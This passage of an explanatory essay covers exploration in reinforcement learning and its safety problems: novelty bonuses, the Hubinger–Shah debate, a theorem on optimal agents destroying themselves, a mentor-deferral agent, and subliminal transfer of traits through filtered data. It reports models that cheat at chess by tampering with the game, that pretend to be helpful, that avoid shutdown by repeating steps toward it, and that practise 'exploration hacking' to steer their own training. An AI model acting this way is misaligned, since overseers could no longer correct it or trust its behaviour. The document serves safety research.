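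A bonus of λ/√N, by contrast, has an average per step that shrinks toward zero over the long run, so making round trips is still the best long-run policy, although the agent may lose time before it settles on it. With λ = 10, the bonus at the means falls to 2 after 25 visits. A fading novelty bonus would also draw the agent less and less to the top of the ladder, because that place soon becomes familiar. Only the lemma therefore carries over to exploration, and only for bonuses that persist and are larger at the means than elsewhere. The lemma is also about long-run averages, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do in a training run of limited length.

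A task policy trained without the bonus would make round trips, provided its training data included the goal. But a separate exploration policy wouldn't help if the task reward itself conflated means with ends, because the task policy would then learn to stop at the means too. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system whose designers want it to shut down. If its reward also gives credit for steps toward shutdown, the system may do best by staying on and repeating those steps indefinitely.

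### One policy with two jobs

Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, raised a concern that applies even if the bonus leaves the agent's goal intact. With ε-greedy exploration, designers can ask separately whether the policy is safe when it isn't exploring and whether its surroundings can tolerate an occasional random action. The second question is ordinary engineering. Designers can't divide the problem this way for a policy trained with a bonus such as RND, because one network has learned both to explore and to do the task, so there is no non-exploring policy they could assume to be safe.

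Suppose an agent has four possible actions, and serious harm requires ten particular actions in a row that a safe policy would never choose. With ε = 0.01, random exploration picks each of these actions one time in 400, so the chance of all ten in a row is about one in 10²⁶. An agent that has learned to seek novelty might carry out the whole sequence on purpose if it led somewhere new. Designers add exploration bonuses so that agents can carry out long sequences like the one in DeepSea.

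Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that Hubinger had treated two kinds of exploration as one. Across episodes, the training algorithm gathers varied experience to find out where the reward is. Within an episode, the policy looks for information that it can use before the episode ends. For example, an agent explores within an episode when it opens drawers to find a key that is in a different drawer each episode. Shah put both RND and ε-greedy exploration in the across-episode group. In this kind of exploration, an algorithm written by people determines what is worth exploring, and the policy doesn't assess the value of information itself.

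Shah also pointed out that "safe exploration" usually means the agent makes no accidental mistakes, which random actions can easily cause. Hubinger replied that ε-greedy exploration was safe only on average, and only in safe environments.

In a later post, Hubinger adopted the distinction between exploration within an episode and exploration across episodes, and revised the account of safe exploration. Ordinary training produces within-episode exploration, because information helps the agent earn more reward. Across-episode exploration generally needs an explicit incentive, which may conflict with earning reward in the current episode. Hubinger therefore described safe exploration as the problem of making across-episode exploration better, and current research as an attempt to make it less harmful. The problem is most serious for systems that learn while in use, such as a car that might crash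 to learn about crashes.

Hubinger also asked whether exploration improves an agent's goal or only its abilities. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit. It may have learned to look for the arrow or for the exit. In a larger maze where the arrow and the exit are in different places, an agent that looks for arrows will explore to find the arrow, but it has no reason to check whether the exit earns the reward. A novelty bonus could lead an explorer to both places, and a task policy trained on the explorer's data could then learn which one earns the reward. In this case, a separate explorer would help correct the task policy's goal.

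Hubinger's concern and Shah's distinction apply to exploration bonuses, because the network learns for itself how to earn a bonus whose formula people wrote. Using a separate exploration policy roughly follows Shah's distinction, since the explorer gathers varied experience across episodes while the task policy explores within an episode when that helps with the task. It also gives designers a task policy trained without the bonus, so they can again ask whether that policy is safe when it isn't exploring.

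An answer to that question doesn't cover the explorer in Decoupled RL, which chooses every action during training. DEEP is closer to the ε-greedy case, because its explorer picks from 64 actions drawn from the task policy. If the task policy gives each of the ten harmful actions a probability of 0.001, the chance that all ten are among the drawn actions when needed is about one in a trillion. This protection is weak early in training, when the task policy hasn't yet learned to avoid anything.

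### Why thorough exploration is dangerous outside a simulator

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. The Atari, robot and mathematics experiments nearly met this assumption, because the researchers could start another attempt after a failure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without it.

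The argument applies to agents that are guaranteed to learn to act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero. Neither condition requires the agent to avoid traps, because an agent in a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as possible from there.

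The theorem also assumes that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to rewards that stay close to 1 forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. Under it, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point where the event is no longer accessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

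The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some course of action five times in a situation that keeps recurring, then never tries it again. Suppose also that a second environment is identical except that the sixth attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits both environments, so in the second one it also never makes the sixth attempt, and it isn't asymptotically optimal there. The guarantee has to hold in every computable environment, so the agent can't stop after five attempts or any other number. The argument needs the No Heaven Assumption because without it, the agent might already be earning nearly perfect rewards and lose almost nothing by stopping.

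Repeatedly taking a risk of destruction then eventually destroys the agent, unless opportunities to take that risk stop recurring. If a course of action has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, for which the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

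The theorem shows that designers can't require an agent to become optimal in every computable environment and also expect it to avoid irreversible dangers. Turner makes a similar point informally about agents that try every action. None of the explorers in the experiments has a guarantee this broad, so the theorem doesn't imply that an RND agent will destroy itself.

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one, which gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the risky action will never give a reward, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the risky action once at the start raises its expected reward per step, adjusted for discounting, from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the risky action still gives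 no reward at step 100, the agent becomes about 99% sure that it never will give one. One more try would then lower its expected reward to at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss something good, as an agent with Kolter and Ng's fast-fading bonus may, but it has a sensible reason to stop.

The theorem applies to whichever policy chooses the actions, so using a separate exploration policy doesn't avoid it. If a physical agent destroys itself or causes other permanent damage while exploring, training the task policy without the bonus doesn't undo the damage.

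### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose the action whenever it needs to explore. The mentor can be a person or an existing system that the designers trust. The rest of the time, Mentee chooses the action it expects to earn the most reward given its current beliefs.

Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more. To estimate this, it calculates how much the results of exploratory bursts of different lengths would be likely to change its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's behavior. Its prior beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so it eventually has less and less reason to defer.

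Cohen and colleagues proved that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent gives little weight to rewards far enough in the future, and that the possibilities it considers include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. In a simple simulated environment with permanent traps, an approximation of Mentee with a weak mentor did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

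This is a form of decoupling in which the explorer gets no novelty bonus. The designers have to trust the mentor not to cause the harm they fear, so an agent that flies aircraft, for example, needs a pilot as its mentor. Alternatively, the agent could explore while a person vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better if the person can recognize every danger. But they suspect that people avoid many complicated dangers only because they would never think of trying the actions involved, and that they wouldn't recognize those dangers when an agent tried them.

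This safety has a drawback, because the guarantee covers only the mentor's level of performance. In DeepSea, if the mentor never found the prize, an agent that never found it either would still meet the guarantee. Mentee may do better by combining what it has learned, but it is not guaranteed to discover a solution the mentor would never try. A mentor is therefore a poor substitute for a novelty bonus on tasks that nobody yet knows how to solve, which is where designers most want one. Mentee is also an idealized agent that reasons about every computable environment, so any practical version has to approximate it.

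### What filtered data can carry

In Exploration-Distillation, the student learns from the explorer only through filtered solutions. Punjwani and Goldblum expect this to keep the novelty bonus from affecting the student. But a filter can remove only what it can detect, and language models can apparently pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits.

Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and sometimes starts naming cats as its favorite animal.

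Traits usually pass from teacher to student only when both come from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original experiments a love of owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Explorers and students in Exploration-Distillation start from the same checkpoint, so they meet this condition. Using different base models may not fully prevent the transfer, however. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

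Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits than a favorite animal. In one experiment, they altered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and trained students on 100,000 number sequences from this teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

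In another experiment, the teacher had learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on number sequences the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Filtering the sequences for French text or women's names would have removed nothing.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a student learning from an explorer. Its students trained on filtered records of work by agents with unsafe tendencies, and some of them acquired those tendencies. The remaining actions were less drastic than those in the comparison data, so copying them should have made the students more cautious. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) likewise reports more misaligned behavior in agent tasks after training on filtered records of tool use, but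 general tests of misalignment did not show the increase.

The teachers in these experiments had no exploration bonus, so we can only infer that an explorer could pass on a hidden preference for novelty, or a habit it acquired while seeking novelty. Punjwani and Goldblum's tests of general abilities and faithful reasoning could miss such a trait.

There are also reasons to doubt that it would transfer. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears when all of a model's weights are updated. It appears with LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small add-on to each layer, and only for some sizes of add-on. In one test, the original model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After LoRA training, the rate was 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on but only 10.3% with the largest. Removing the standard system prompt during testing lowered the medium-size rate to 12.9%. Dubiński and colleagues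 used LoRA for all their students, so their results don't rule out that the effect depends on LoRA. Punjwani and Goldblum don't mention LoRA in their training settings, which suggests that they updated all the weights.

The student's visible behavior gives mixed evidence. With the largest bonus weight, the student's answers became less varied even though the explorer's became more varied. Over four rounds with smaller weights, the student's range of solution methods grew until it nearly matched the explorer's, but the student's wording became less varied. Punjwani and Goldblum wanted the student to learn the wider range of methods, so that range isn't evidence of a hidden trait.

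A direct test would train two explorers that differ only in whether they receive the bonus, filter their solutions in the same way, train a student on each set and compare the students on unrelated tasks. The comparison should also include prompts close to the explorers' own task, because *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment transfers most strongly to prompts that share the task on which the teacher was misaligned.

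Traits can also pass through scores, without the student reading the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favorite animal scored them. The student trained on these scores with GRPO. In 17 of 46 valid settings, its preference moved measurably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family. In Exploration-Distillation, a program scores the student's answers, so traits can't pass this way. They could if designers used the explorer, or another copy of the base model, as the judge.

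Some older methods are less exposed. Offline retraining starts the task policy from new random weights, so it doesn't share a trained base with the explorer. The first phase of Go-Explore finds routes through random actions, so there is no trained explorer whose traits could pass to the final policy.

### Exploring motives as well as actions

Riché and colleagues argued in March 2026 that a language model explores different motivations as well as different actions during reinforcement learning. By motivations they mean high-level internal features that shape its behavior across many situations, without claiming that the model has feelings. Reward is weak evidence of which motivations are behind an action, because a model that is helpful and one that only pretends to be helpful can behave identically in training and earn the same reward.

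Researchers have strong commercial reasons to improve how models explore actions, but fewer reasons to control which motivations a model tries. Riché and colleagues think this neglect offers an opportunity. If designers forbid some highly rewarded actions, training pushes the model to find a way around the ban. If they influence only the model's motivation, it can still earn the full reward, so training should put less pressure on it to evade that influence.

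In inoculation prompting, for example, designers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable in this exercise. The model may still take the shortcut, but it becomes less likely to behave badly elsewhere. In other experiments, training on correct solutions still increased cheating if the model's written reasoning had considered exploits. Both results suggest that training reinforces some of the thinking that accompanies an action. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has cleanly separated the effect of exploring motivations from that of exploring actions.

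Exploration-Distillation's bonus depends on the explorer's internal activations, so it may reward an unfamiliar persona or motive as well as an unfamiliar solution method. The filter could accept a correct solution whatever thinking produced it. Nobody has shown that this happens, but designers could look for it by comparing the explorer's activations with the original model's on the solutions that pass the filter.

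A model that understood its training could also choose what to explore in order to influence how training changes it, which researchers call exploration hacking. With a separate explorer, the student doesn't inherit the explorer's weights, but it still trains on examples the explorer chose. If the explorer avoided certain solutions, they would be missing from the student's first stage of training, and the student would learn them only if it found them later in its own practice.
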